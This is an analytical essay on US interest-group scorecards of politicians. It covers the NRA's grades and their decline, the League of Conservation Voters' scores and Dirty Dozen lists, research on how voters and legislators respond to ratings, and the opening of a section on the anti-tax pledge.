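The NRA was already leaning towards the Republicans in 1994. Former NRA officials and consultants from both parties told The American Prospect (2001) that it had coordinated closely with the party, though the NRA denied this. Even so, voters elected 67 A-rated Democrats to Congress in 2008, about a quarter of the party's members there, according to The New York Times' *The N.R.A. Has Trump. But It Has Lost Allies in Congress*. After the 2018 elections, Congress had three A-rated Democrats.

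Candidates' grades changed in the same way. The Trace (2018), a news site that covers gun violence, found that the share of Democratic candidates with an A fell from 29% in 2010 to 1.2% in 2018, while about 93% of Republicans had one. The Trace (2020) reported that only one Democratic candidate for Congress had an A in 2020. That candidate, Collin Peterson of Minnesota, lost his seat that November. In 2022, none of about 450 Democratic candidates had an A, according to a count that Newser relayed.

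Part of the change came from new members, since no newly elected Democrat had arrived with an A after 2012. But the NRA also lowered the grades of 65 sitting Democrats and 18 Republicans between 2008 and 2018. Many of the Democrats had moved towards gun control after mass shootings. The NRA may also have become stricter, but the grades alone are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

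Defying the NRA was fairly safe. Of those 83 downgraded members, 11 lost a re-election, while 14 of the 31 whose grades improved lost. This does not prove that defying the NRA wins votes, because the Democrats who moved towards it were probably already in trouble in conservative districts. Among Republicans, 28% of the downgraded members lost, compared with 11% of the upgraded, but the New York Times found no case in which a candidate with a better NRA grade had replaced a Republican who defied the group. Brian Mast of Florida fell from an A to an F after endorsing a ban on assault weapons in 2018, and he won his primary easily.

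The grades now gave voters little information beyond the party label. They also became useful to the NRA's opponents, since many Democrats took pride in an F. In 2018, after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, the NRA removed its old grades from its website. According to InfluenceWatch, a spokesperson said they were "not relevant after the election". Everytown, a gun-control group, had kept copies and published them.

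The NRA could no longer rely on pro-gun Democrats to block gun restrictions when their party controlled Congress. In 2010, Chris Cox, the head of NRA-ILA, credited these Democrats with preventing new restrictions while their party held the presidency, a wide House majority and, for a time, 60 Senate seats. In 2008, both main candidates had an A in 90 congressional races, so an A-rated candidate would win either way. By 2018, there were seven such races.

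### An organisation in trouble

In August 2020 New York's attorney general sued to dissolve the NRA, accusing its leaders of spending its money on themselves. The NRA filed for bankruptcy, but a judge dismissed the bankruptcy case in May 2021, as Fortune reported. Another judge later ruled out dissolving the organization. LaPierre resigned in January 2024, and the next month a jury found that he had misspent millions of dollars.

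The NRA's annual legal, audit and tax costs rose from just over $4 million in 2017 to almost $47 million in 2021, according to Ohio State News' *NRA vulnerable as it seeks financial recovery*. Between 2019 and 2021, its spending on programmes such as firearms training fell by nearly $53 million, to $75 million.

NRA members paid $83 million in dues in 2022 and $51.7 million in 2024, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Smoking Gun, a site critical of the gun industry, calculated that the 2024 figure was 30% of the 2018 one. The NRA says it has about 5.5 million members. That would mean average dues of about $9, which seems low even though life members pay nothing each year. In 2024 the NRA took in $176 million, spent $209 million and sold nearly $40 million of investments. NOTUS's *The NRA Is Selling Off Its Investments to Make Ends Meet* found that less than $33 million of investments remained.

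The NRA's election spending also fell, from more than $50 million in 2016 to less than $30 million in 2020. In the 2018 midterms, gun-control groups outspent it for the first time. In October 2026, a writer on the gun-rights site Bearing Arms conceded the disadvantage in the headline *We're Losing the Fundraising War* (Knighton, 2026).

The NRA's finances have since steadied. The combined net assets of the NRA and its related bodies grew by 13.7% in 2025 as legal costs fell, according to The Reload's *NRA Slashed Legal Costs, Stalled Decline Despite Continued Member Dues Drop* (2026). But dues fell by another 7.2%, so the recovery came more from cutting costs than from winning back members. LaPierre's allies have also all left the board, according to News2A's *NRA 2.0*.

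### Why the laws changed less

The only advance for gun control in Washington as the NRA weakened was a modest 2022 law that tightened checks on buyers under 21 and funded state programmes. Fifteen Republican senators voted for it. In 2025 a Republican Congress abolished the $200 tax on silencers and short-barrelled guns, which was part of the 1934 law that the NRA had fought. In September 2026 the Justice Department declared the ban on selling handguns to people aged 18 to 20 unconstitutional, and in October the federal firearms agency decided to stop enforcing large parts of the 1934 law, as NRA-ILA reported.

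Part of the explanation is that blocking a law takes less power than passing one. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and a bill to extend background checks got only 54 in April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children at a school in Connecticut. Much of the legal protection for gun owners also came from the Supreme Court, which ruled in 2008 that the Constitution protects an individual right to own a gun and in 2022 that it protects carrying one in public. The justices have lifetime appointments and so do not depend on the NRA's grades, although the NRA had helped to elect the presidents and senators who chose them.

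Republican politicians also no longer need the NRA to tell them what their voters want. In WNYC's *Why a Weakened N.R.A. Still Gets What it Wants*, the reporter Mike Spies argued that people should stop attributing the party's position on guns to the lobby. Gallup's *Record U.S. Partisan Divide on Views of the NRA* reported that 88% of Republicans and 24% of Democrats viewed the NRA favourably in 2018, the widest gap in 29 years of polling. The political scientist Matthew Lacombe has traced how the NRA helped build a shared identity among gun owners, and that identity can outlast the organisation's finances. Rival groups can also speak for gun owners. Hanks, for example, let his NRA membership lapse but still belonged to Gun Owners of America.

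The Brennan Center published an argument in 2021 that gun rights had changed from a voting issue in its own right into one item on the Republican list. The evidence was a poll taken just after the 2020 election, in which only 1% of Americans named guns as the biggest issue facing the new president. The poll is weak evidence, because people could name something else during a pandemic and still refuse to vote for a candidate who wanted to restrict guns. But gun owners who always vote Republican have given up the leverage that comes from being willing to switch parties.

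Gun policy therefore depends increasingly on which party governs. Texas dropped its permit requirement for carrying a handgun in 2021, while New York has kept adding restrictions. After the November 2026 midterms gave Democrats full control of Pennsylvania's government, NRA-ILA called the result an "anti-gun trifecta". The next administration could also reverse the decisions of September and October 2026, since neither changed the law. Edwards (2026) responded to the midterms in *The NRA's Post-Election Warning Raises a Much Bigger Question* by raising the need for pro-gun efforts in both parties.

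## What has the environmental scorecard achieved?

Leaders of the environmental movement founded the League of Conservation Voters (LCV) in 1970, after the first Earth Day drew about 20 million people to teach-ins and rallies that April. LCV began rating members of Congress the same year, six years before the NRA set up a PAC. LCV's problem is that most Americans want clean air and water but few choose a candidate on that basis. The NRA, by contrast, represents a minority whom politicians expect to vote on guns.

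### From roll calls to a percentage

Each year about two dozen experts, most of them from environmental groups such as the Sierra Club, recommend which votes in Congress LCV should count. They consider how important each vote was nationally, how close it was and whether the list covers a range of issues, according to LCV's *2025 LCV National Environmental Scorecard* (2026). They usually leave out votes on which nearly everyone agreed, since these do not separate allies from opponents.

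A member's score is the share of the chosen votes on which he or she sided with LCV. Under LCV's *Methodology*, a missed vote counts as a vote against the environment, though since 2019 LCV has excused absences for medical leave, family leave and disasters. Before 1987 it was more lenient, scoring only the votes a member cast and deducting one to three points for each unexcused absence. If Congress never votes on something LCV considers a priority, LCV may score whether members cosponsored a bill. It occasionally counts one vote twice, as it did in 2025 for the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a Republican tax law that cut back subsidies for clean energy.

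The record of Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, shows how LCV calculates its scores. LCV chose 32 House votes in 2025 and counted the tax law twice, making 33. LCV's *Brian Fitzpatrick* credits him with 25 of the 33, or 76%. Each ordinary vote was worth about three points, and the tax law about six. His lifetime score pools all his scored votes since 2017. He voted LCV's way on 185 of those 262, or 71%. Averaging his nine annual scores would give 70%, because the 19 votes of 2022 would count as much as the 36 of 2023.

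The score makes votes traceable, in Arnold's sense, on an issue where few politicians admit to taking the unpopular side. But a roll call can mislead. LCV's *Election Report* on the 1972 campaign describes how Sherman Tribbitt, a Delaware legislator, voted against a popular bill to keep heavy industry off the coast, then changed his vote once he saw it had a majority. He then ran for governor as a supporter of the law. His opponent, Governor Russell Peterson, had pushed the law through and had a recording of Tribbitt switching his vote. Peterson still lost, narrowly, after a campaign mostly about taxes.

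### How the parties moved apart

Using LCV's ratings, Karol (2018) found in *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* that most members of Congress had mixed records on the environment in 1969 and 1970. Democrats scored only modestly higher on average. Many southern and western Democrats voted against LCV's positions, while some Republicans, mainly from the north-east, voted for them. Dykstra points out in *Keeping score on the environment* that even in 1980, Newt Gingrich, a future Republican speaker of the House, scored 50%, and Al Gore scored 35%.

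The gap has since become almost as wide as possible. In the table, the 2017 averages come from Mother Jones' *Congress Just Got a Whole Lot of F’s on Their Environmental Report* (2018), and those for 2019 and the years before 2017 come from Dykstra. The 2025 figures are estimates based on the state averages and individual scores in LCV's *National Environmental Scorecard 2025*, and they count the two independent senators as Democrats.

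| Year and chamber | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980, House | 54% | 37% | 17 points |
| 2000, House | 77% | 17% | 60 points |
| 2017, House | 94% | 5% | 89 points |
| 2017, Senate | 93% | 1% | 92 points |
| 2019, House | 95% | 13% | 82 points |
| 2025, Senate | about 96% | about 3% | about 93 points |

Scores depend on what Congress votes on as well as members' views. Senate Republicans averaged 14% in 2016, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Partisan Divide in Congress Wider Than Ever on Environmental Issues*, and 1% in 2017. Their views probably hadn't changed that quickly, but a Republican president had taken office, and eight of the 19 Senate votes that LCV scored in 2017 were on confirming his nominees, according to Eos' *Environmental Ratings Lowest Ever for Congressional Republicans*.

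The parties' long-term divergence is real, though, and Karol tested whether geography explains it. Southerners made up 16% of congressional Republicans in 1971–72 and 45% in 2015–16, so the parties might have diverged simply because they came to represent different places. Karol looked at states with one senator from each party, where both answered to the same voters. The gap within those pairs was about as wide as the gap between the parties across the whole Senate, so geography cannot be the main cause.

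LCV used to support candidates from both parties. Four of the 13 candidates it funded in 1972 were Republicans, and it endorsed Delaware's Republican senator, Caleb Boggs, over his young challenger, Joe Biden. In 2002 it was still taking sides in Republican primaries, including one in Iowa where the sitting congressman had a lifetime score of 7% (*LCV Endorses Gail Boliver in Iowa-4 Republican Primary*, 2002). By contrast, *LCV Action Fund Congratulates Endorsed Candidates on Michigan, Missouri, Virginia, and Washington* (2026) named 16 primary winners in Michigan, Missouri and Virginia, all of them Democrats.

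As with the NRA's grades, the score now adds little information beyond a member's party. For 2025, LCV gave more than 170 House Republicans a zero and 118 House Democrats 100%. LCV suggests that constituents phone a low-scoring member and say what the member must do to earn their support, but this is an empty threat from someone who would never vote for a Republican. Policy has also become less stable. In 2022 Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the country's largest investment in clean energy, with no Republican votes, and in 2025 Republicans cut it back with no Democratic votes.

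LCV's choice of votes may make it harder to win Republicans back. The NRA grades candidates only on guns, but LCV also scores votes on workers' rights, some judicial nominees and election law. In 2025 it scored a vote on a bill requiring people to prove their citizenship when registering to vote. LCV argues that environmental protection depends on a fair democracy, but a Republican who wanted to protect forests would still lose points for supporting that bill. Most of the votes concerned energy, pollution or public land, so this explains only a little of the gap, but it gives conservatives an easy reason to dismiss the score.

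### The Dirty Dozen

About two weeks after the first Earth Day, its organisers placed an advertisement naming 12 House members they intended to defeat. They worked through a group called Environmental Action and called their targets the Dirty Dozen. Legal Planet's *The Dirty Dozen Rides Again?* (2019) quotes Denis Hayes, Earth Day's national coordinator, on how they chose the targets. Each had a terrible environmental record, was in a tight race, and came from a district with a serious local environmental problem that voters cared about.

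Seven of the 12 lost, two Democrats and five Republicans, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. The first to lose was George Fallon of Baltimore, who chaired the House Public Works Committee and opposed mass transit. He was defeated in his primary. Hayes said this made politicians of all kinds feel vulnerable. But two years later, LCV said that Fallon's successor as chairman had been ineffectual and that few of the remaining committee members cared about the environment.

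In 1972 LCV's main target was Wayne Aspinall, the Colorado Democrat who chaired the House Interior Committee and had scored zero on its chart. LCV gave $16,300 to Alan Merson, a land-use planning consultant, who beat Aspinall in the primary by nearly 2,000 votes. Merson's supporters had sent every Democratic voter a magazine article that rated all congressmen and called for Aspinall's removal. Aspinall blamed redistricting, which may well have contributed. Merson then lost the general election to a Republican, but Aspinall's bill to favour mining and logging on federal land died without a vote in the full House. Four other senior members of the committee lost that year, which gave younger members more sympathetic to conservation a chance to take over its subcommittees.

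Grunge's *What Did The Dirty Dozen Mean In 1970?* reports that four of Environmental Action's 12 targets lost in 1972 and eight lost in 1974. LCV launched its own Dirty Dozen in 1996, according to the campaign group Oil Change International. LCV's lists can include candidates of either party who consistently oppose environmental protection, but only in races it thinks it has a serious chance of affecting.

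The League of Conservation Voters (LCV) says that nearly 70% of the candidates it has targeted for defeat since 2012 have lost. LCV deliberately picks races it might win, which is a sensible way to spend money but means that the success rate shows very little about what the money achieved. If it named 12 candidates who each had an even chance, about six would lose without any help from LCV. A fairer test would compare LCV's targets with similar candidates in equally close races that it left alone.

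Incumbency also helped the 2022 list. LCV Victory Fund (2024), the group's super PAC, counted ten defeats among 12 targets, but eight of the ten losers were challenging sitting Democrats, going by the races described in LCV's *Nine Dirty Dozen Members Defeated So Far* (2022). Backing incumbents inflates a success rate, as it did the NRA's, and every senator who sought re-election in 2022 won. The 1970 result is more impressive because all 12 targets were incumbents.

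LCV may still have changed the outcome of some 2022 races. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada won by fewer than 8,000 votes after LCV spent $3.8 million and its canvassers had 65,000 conversations with voters. Many other groups campaigned for her as well, so nobody can say which of them made the difference. In Colorado, LCV spent $7.3 million supporting Michael Bennet, who won by more than 14 points and would almost certainly have won without it.

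LCV had recognised this kind of problem 50 years earlier. In November 1972, 43 of the 57 candidates it endorsed won, but LCV warned in its report against treating this as a measure of environmental strength, because most were incumbents.

### From $70,000 to $120 million

LCV spent almost $70,000 on campaign contributions in 1972. In 2024 it spent $120 million on elections, its largest total ever, according to LCV's *LCV President Gene Karpinski to Step Down Next Year* (2024). That is more than 200 times as much, even after inflation. Most of the money now helps one party. In 2020 its super PAC spent about $10 million opposing Donald Trump and $7 million supporting Joe Biden. LCV put Trump on its Dirty Dozen list again in 2024, and he won the election.

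The 1972 report argued that the movement needed local committees because no national organisation could explain so many candidates to voters in such different places. Georgia's committee was six months old and had already endorsed 28 candidates, 20 of whom won. When a state legislator blocked a bill to protect scenic rivers, the committee exposed his financial ties to riverside developers, and he lost his seat. There are now more than 30 state affiliates, according to Michigan LCV's *Pioneering leader of Conservation Voter Movement steps down after 18-year tenure*, and the national staff grew from 30 to nearly 200 in 18 years. State groups matter more when Congress is deadlocked or hostile, because states can pass their own climate laws.

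### Popular with voters, but rarely decisive

LCV noticed in 1972 that the environment did best in referendums. Californians approved strict limits on coastal development with 55% of the vote, although opponents spent over $1 million and conservationists only $120,000. In a referendum, nobody has to give up a preferred candidate or weigh coastal protection against taxes. Broad, mild support can therefore win when the issue is on the ballot by itself, and still fail to protect a governor like Peterson. Wheeler's bloc was small, but it could influence candidate races because its members would switch their votes over a single issue.

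This weakness is easy to miss in polls. When LCV surveyed voters in seven Dirty Dozen races in 1998, 84% called the environment a very or somewhat important factor in their decision, according to San Diego Earth Times' *Victory for the environment in key national races*. But voters can call any number of issues important, and the question didn't measure whether they would desert their party over this one. In 2019, a Legal Planet writer knew of no incumbent who had won or lost mainly because of climate change. The defeats of Aspinall and Fallon suggest that an environmental record can help to unseat an incumbent, particularly in a primary, where voters don't have to change parties. Few cases from recent decades are as clear.

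LCV has increasingly campaigned on economic concerns instead. Its 2022 advertisements emphasised lower costs and clean energy jobs, and in 2026 it courted voters it called "Energy Bill Voters". After Democrats won both houses of Congress that November, LCV's *The Energy Election* (2026) attributed the victory to anger at rising bills. *Democrats Seize Congress, Statehouses in Referendum on the Economy* (Lavelle and Gearino, 2026) gave a similar account. This message helps LCV's allies while Republicans govern and prices rise. But people who vote on their energy bills are not committed to the environment, and they could turn against Democrats just as readily if bills rose while Democrats governed.

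The Environmental Voter Project tries to raise turnout among people who already care about the environment. Nathaniel Stinnett founded the nonpartisan group in Boston in 2015 because he believed that many Americans who put the environment first don't vote. The group uses statistical models to identify registered voters who probably rank the environment or climate as their top priority, then checks public records to see which of them seldom vote. Its volunteers urge these people to vote in every election, including local ones, using social pressure such as reminders that whether someone voted is a public record. They don't endorse candidates or try to change anyone's mind, and they generally don't mention the environment.

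Campaigns use the same records to decide whom to poll and canvass, so politicians hear more from people who vote regularly. Stinnett hopes that candidates will pay more attention to the environment if more of the people their campaigns contact are environmentalists. The approach is easier to test than the Dirty Dozen because the group can leave a random set of people uncontacted and compare turnout afterwards.

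However, a new voter, like an abstention, changes the margin by only one vote, half as much as a voter who switches candidates. If nearly all the new voters support Democrats, Republicans have little reason to compete for them. New voters could have more influence in local elections and Democratic primaries, where turnout is low and candidates cannot rely on party loyalty to win.

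## Do ratings change how people and legislators vote?

The NRA and LCV rate politicians because they believe ratings can change behaviour. To affect how people vote, a rating would have to reach voters, be understood and change which candidate they choose. To affect Congress, it would have to lead legislators to change their votes to raise or protect their scores. People often present evidence on one of these points as evidence on another, but a rating that doesn't sway voters could still frighten a legislator who assumes they are watching.

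Getting noticed is hard in itself. Between 1999 and 2010, 249 organisations issued 105,893 ratings of US senators, or about 1,000 for each seat.

### Shortcuts on a crowded ballot

The optimistic view of ratings draws heavily on a vote in November 1988, when Californians chose among five rival measures to reform car insurance. The insurance industry sponsored Propositions 104 and 106, trial lawyers backed 100, and a dissident insurer wrote 101. Ralph Nader supported Proposition 103, which would cut rates by 20%. The industry spent $60 million, a state record according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103*, and channelled some of it through organisations that sounded like consumer groups. No measure belonged to either party, so party loyalty was little help to voters.

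Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, used an exit poll to test what voters knew about the contents of the ballot measures and, separately, whether they knew which ones the insurance industry supported. Voters who knew little about the contents but did know the industry's position voted almost exactly like the best-informed group, who knew both.

Lupia's knowledge scale was flawed because it gave people points for leaving wrong answers blank. In principle, someone who answered nothing could score 13, when 10 counted as well informed. Simulated respondents who guessed at random reached 10 nearly half the time. A later reanalysis deducted points for wrong answers and ignored blanks. The table shows the percentage-point gap between poorly informed voters and the best-informed group under each method.

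| Measure | Original scale, knew industry's position | Original scale, did not know it | Corrected scale, knew industry's position | Corrected scale, did not know it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 100 | 0.5 | 27.8 | 8.4 | 31.5 |
| Proposition 101 | 2.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Proposition 103 | 0.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 35.8 |
| Proposition 104 | 0.0 | 17.8 | 6.4 | 17.8 |
| Proposition 106 | 2.0 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 35.2 |

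People who knew only the industry's position no longer match the best-informed voters almost perfectly, but they are still closer to them than people who knew only the measures' contents. This holds for all five measures and on either scale.

However, voters were not randomly assigned to know the industry's position, and those who knew it may have followed the campaign more closely or already disliked insurers. Non-experimental research on ballot campaigns has often failed to settle such questions. *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?* notes that some studies found campaign spending had no effect on outcomes, while others found that it could add votes against a measure but not for it.

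Kevin Arceneaux and Robin Kolodny (2009) ran a randomised test in a real campaign. In 2006 a well-known liberal group endorsed the Democrats in two close races for the Pennsylvania legislature and canvassed its core supporters, along with Republicans it thought might cross party lines. The Republicans instead took the endorsement as a reason to vote against the Democrat. The canvass thus helped some Republicans who knew little about politics to vote in line with their own views.

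Monika McDermott found a similar split over endorsements from the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. They raised support for a candidate among liberals, including those who did not belong to a union, and lowered it among conservatives. An endorsement that wins over 4% of a group's supporters and repels 4% of its opponents gains the candidate nothing if the electorate contains equal numbers of each. The NRA largely avoided this problem by printing its grades in a magazine for its own members.

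### When people misread the rating

The voters in Lupia's study who benefited from the shortcut knew which side the insurers were on. In October 2017 three political scientists checked whether Americans know as much about the groups that rate Congress. They asked each of 3,178 people how liberal or conservative two groups were, drawn from the 45 interest groups with the largest campaign receipts in 2016. About 40% of the answers were "don't know". People were only about ten percentage points more likely to call a liberal group liberal than to call a conservative group liberal. Liberals most often called the groups liberal, moderates most often called them moderate, and conservatives most often called them conservative.

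The same researchers then ran two experiments, with 3,958 people in February 2018 and 3,892 in March 2020. They told each person the name and party of their House representative. A quarter of the first sample and everyone in the second also saw a group's actual rating of that representative, out of 100. The participants then guessed how the representative had voted on eight or nine bills.

In the first experiment, people who saw no rating guessed 68% of the votes correctly, compared with the 50% expected from chance. Seeing a rating from a group that worked on a bill's subject made people 0.3 percentage points less accurate about that bill, which is indistinguishable from no effect. In the second experiment, ratings made people 1.7 points more accurate, and nearly all of the gain came from ratings by the Human Rights Campaign, which works on gay and transgender rights. Even people who knew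 a lot about politics improved by only 2.6 points in the first experiment and 3.6 in the second, and neither gain was statistically significant.

People knew that a high score meant the group usually agreed with the representative. They did not know what the group wanted, and on average they assumed it wanted the same things they did, a mistake the researchers called "heuristic projection". In the first experiment, people who saw a positive rating thought the representative agreed with them on more of the eight or nine bills than people who saw a negative rating did, but the difference was only about a third of a bill on average.

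In the second experiment, a positive rating also raised people's support for their representative by 0.15 standard deviations. Democrats and Republicans typically differ by about one standard deviation on this scale. Support rose whether or not the group shared the person's views. A voter who wants higher taxes on the rich might therefore reward a representative for a perfect score from Americans for Prosperity, a group that campaigns against taxes.

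These were surveys, and the effects might fade within days or disappear once an opponent explained what the group stood for. McDermott's result also doesn't fit well with them, since the conservatives in her study recognised the AFL-CIO as an opponent. But the experiments are the strongest evidence on ratings themselves because they used real groups and people's actual representatives. They undermine the assumption that publishing a score at least does no harm, and may also explain why candidates are keen to advertise approval from almost any group. The campaign websites of members of Congress list more than ten group endorsements on average.

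A rating could be most useful when a politician breaks with their party. *Heuristics Behaving Badly* compared what Americans believed in 2006 about their senators' positions on seven prominent votes with the senators' actual votes. People interested in politics were the most likely to be right when a senator voted with the party but the most likely to be wrong when a senator voted against it, apparently because they had relied on the party label. A trusted group could have corrected them. Few members of Congress now break with their party on guns or the environment, so there are fewer such mistakes to correct.

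### How scorecards make moderates look extreme

A voter who knows exactly what a group stands for can still be misled by its scores. Groups usually leave out near-unanimous votes, as LCV does, and James Snyder argued in 1992 that this makes legislators look more extreme than they are, an effect he called artificial extremism.

In a simple example, 11 legislators are spaced evenly along a line from 0 to 100, where 100 is complete agreement with the group. They vote on ten bills, each more demanding than the one before. Everyone at 10 or above supports the mildest bill, everyone at 20 or above supports the next, and so on, until only the legislator at 100 supports the most demanding. A legislator at 30 therefore votes the group's way three times out of ten, and one at 70 does so seven times. If the group counts all ten votes, each legislator's percentage score equals his or her position.

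Now suppose the group counts only the four closest votes, which split the legislators 7–4, 6–5, 5–6 and 4–7. The last column shows what happens if it instead counts only the five most demanding bills.

| Legislator's position | All ten votes | Four closest votes | Five most demanding bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 40 | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
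| 60 | 60% | 75% | 20% |
| 70 | 70% | 100% | 40% |
| 90 | 90% | 100% | 80% |

If a scorecard counts only close votes, a legislator who would score 30 on a broader set of votes can get a zero, the same as a committed opponent, and one who would score 70 can get 100, the same as the most loyal members. The gap between them then grows from 40 points to 100, even though their votes haven't changed.

*The R 2 = .93* (Brunell, Koetzle and colleagues, 1999) found a pattern in real ratings that is closer to the last column. It compared scores from 1971 to 1996 by Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal group, and the American Conservative Union (ACU). Each group spread its allies across a range of scores and bunched its opponents near zero. House Republicans averaged 16.7 on the ADA's scale, with a standard deviation of 18.7, while Democrats averaged 63.8, with a standard deviation of 28.1.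 The ACU gave House members a zero 1,031 times, but the ADA gave the same member 100 in only 18.5% of those cases. A zero from an opposing group is therefore weak evidence of how far a politician's views are from that group's.

The scores put legislators in roughly the right order. The two groups rarely picked the same votes (in 1995, only one of the ADA's 20 Senate votes was also used by the other group), but the correlation between their House scores was −0.92. The scores are less reliable for measuring how far apart legislators are. Used alone, ADA scores understated the link between ideology and party loyalty by about a tenth. For some academic purposes the distortion hardly matters. The bias from artificial extremism turned out to be small, for example, in a debate about whether congressional committees are more extreme than their chambers.

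Artificial extremism also does not account for the widening gap between the parties in LCV's scores, because an unchanged rule for choosing which votes to score cannot widen the gap by itself, though it can make real growth look larger. Ratings by organisations with no policy to promote have problems too, as *"The Most Liberal Senator"?* argued after such scores became an issue in the 2004 Democratic presidential primaries.

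### Do legislators vote for the score?

A group can easily produce figures that look like evidence of influence. A senator who sides with LCV on 30 of its 33 scored votes gets 91% whether she fears LCV, agrees with it or has never heard of it. The score is calculated from her votes, so it has to match them. It will usually predict her other environmental votes too, because her beliefs and constituents influence both. *Lobbying and Democracy* notes that most research finds a strong correlation between legislators' votes and opinion in their districts. District opinion alone could therefore lead a legislator to vote with a group that had never contacted her.

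Charnock's *More Than a Score* (2018) draws on the archives of the ADA and a conservative counterpart, Americans for Constitutional Action. Both groups directed campaign resources to incumbents they rated highly, which complicates the comparison further, and over time each favoured one party. They hoped to drive the parties apart, partly by using scores to discourage legislators who departed from their party's ideology. Political scientists later used the same scores as neutral evidence that the parties had moved apart. The archives show what the groups intended, but the parties might have separated without their efforts.

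A better test uses the announcements groups make before a vote. In April 2024 Common Cause (2024), which campaigns on voting rights and government ethics, sent every senator a list of the votes and bills it would include in that year's scorecard. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce counts only votes on which it has formally told Congress its position. If scores affect how legislators vote, they should side with a group more often on votes it has announced than on similar votes it has not.

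*Scoring the Senate* (Roberts and Bell, 2008) found that party leaders in the Senate generally got the results they wanted, but some senators were willing to break with their party when particular groups announced that they would score a vote. This is the most direct evidence that scorecards change votes. However, groups are likely to announce scoring for the votes they care about most. They will also be phoning offices, mobilising members and talking to donors about those votes, so the defections may owe more to these other efforts than to the score.

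An award threshold could help to separate the effect of ratings from the effect of lobbying. Suppose that a group gives an award to anyone who sides with it on at least 16 of 20 votes. After 18 votes, a member with 15 needs one more to qualify, while a member with 17 has already qualified and one with 12 no longer can. All three face the same lobbying, so if only the member with 15 tends to move towards the group, the award is the likely cause.

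In the 2010s, many Republicans dreaded a "key vote" alert from Heritage Action, the political partner of the conservative Heritage Foundation. According to NOTUS, the group released its scores in real time, so a member who voted against its position could expect many calls from activists and, in extreme cases, a primary challenger. It also scored procedural votes, including those on the rules for debating a bill, which party leaders normally expect to win with their own members. A former leadership aide recalled that this infuriated the leaders because it exposed how little control they had.

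By the time NOTUS spoke to Republicans, while Donald Trump was out of office, much of the fear had gone. A former senior Heritage official said that a bad score no longer mattered if Trump liked the member. Mike Kelly of Pennsylvania, a Trump ally, had fallen from 96% in one Congress to 49% in the next and said he wasn't worried. (The fall may not mean that Kelly changed much. Groseclose, Levitt and Snyder (2014), in *Comparing Interest Group Scores across Time and Chambers*, point out that scores from different years use different votes, so the scale itself can shift and stretch.)

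None of these sources is neutral. Politicians rarely admit to obeying an outside group, and Senator Josh Hawley, who had a perfect score, insisted that he had never changed a vote for one. Heritage Action has an interest in claiming that its influence has not waned. It said congressional staff still called to ask which votes it would score, sometimes in frustration because their boss had missed one. If so, their offices probably cared about the scores, although a member can want a good score for a campaign leaflet without changing any votes to get it.

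Legislators' concern about ratings may be rational even if most voters misunderstand them, because the people who phone a member's office after a key vote do know what Heritage Action wants. Politicians may also overestimate how much attention other voters pay, as the 2025 experiments on traceability suggested.

### Whom voters believe

In *The Democratic Dilemma*, Lupia (2004) sets out a model, developed with Mathew McCubbins, of when advice helps someone who knows little. A voter must choose between two options, and a speaker tells her which is better. A knowledgeable speaker will tell the truth if he shares her interests and lie if his interests conflict with hers. If the options look equally good beforehand and there is a 70% chance that a knowledgeable speaker shares her interests, following the advice gives her the right answer 70% of the time. If the chance is only 40%, she would do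 better tossing a coin. So she should follow the advice only if she thinks the speaker knows something and more likely than not shares her interests.

Voters can still be wrong about whose side a group is on. In heuristic projection, people overestimate the chance that an unfamiliar group shares their interests, and then believe what it says.

Lupia and McCubbins tested the model by paying people a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. Participants got advice from someone who might profit from their errors. The advice worked when the adviser faced a large enough penalty for lying, or when the truth was likely enough to come out. They also ran a telephone survey of 1,464 people about prison spending. They told some that the conservative talk show host Rush Limbaugh supported or opposed it, told others the same about his liberal counterpart Phil Donahue, and told the rest neither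 host's opinion. Lupia concluded that a host's influence depended on whether people thought him knowledgeable and usually agreed with him, and that ideology mattered only by affecting those judgements.

This helps explain why the NRA's grades had more influence than most. The researchers who found so much confusion about ratings thought the NRA might be an exception because it gets heavy press coverage and has a large, active membership. Its members joined because they shared its aims, so they were unlikely to mistake which side it was on. The same holds for other membership groups. At the 1984 Democratic caucuses, delegates who belonged to unions, teachers' organisations or the National Organization for Women were more inclined to vote and lobby for Walter Mondale when their group had endorsed him.

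The effect of a rating also depends on the kind of contest. In a general election, voters can already infer from the party label most of what they would learn from a rating. Party labels don't help in a primary, and California's insurance ballot measures had none. The Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll: Nader's Proposal Is Sole Insurance Plan Favored* found that 70% of voters on those measures, including 60% of Republicans, had a favourable view of Nader. Few new groups can draw on a reputation like that, but they can state their policy goals next to the grade. In experiments, people given extra information about a group could work out what its endorsement meant.

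## Do pledges and litmus tests bind politicians?

A scorecard records votes a politician has already cast. To try to settle votes in advance, some groups collect pledges, which are written public promises to vote a stated way if elected. Some also apply a litmus test, one position a candidate must hold to get their support. Americans for Tax Reform, run by the activist Grover Norquist, has collected promises against tax increases since 1986. The Susan B. Anthony List, which dates from the early 1990s, supports only candidates who oppose abortion. Each ended up with most congressional Republicans on its side and almost no Democrats.

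### A promise in 58 words

The Taxpayer Protection Pledge is 58 words long (MPR News, 2015) and contains two promises, which Gale and Kelly (2004) describe in *The “No New Taxes” Pledge*. The signer will oppose any increase in marginal income tax rates, the rates on the last dollar earned, for people or businesses. The signer will also oppose any net reduction in deductions and credits unless further cuts in tax rates match it dollar for dollar. Without the second promise, a legislator could raise taxes by cutting deductions instead of raising rates. For example, taking a $10,000 deduction away from a family with a 25% marginal rate costs the family $2,500.

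Candidates for governor of New Hampshire first used an anti-tax pledge in 1972, according to *Common Questions Asked About the Taxpayer Protection Pledge* by Americans for Tax Reform, Grover Norquist's group. The group took the idea national in 1986 with Ronald Reagan's endorsement, when many taxpayers feared that politicians would use a tax reform bill to hide a tax increase.

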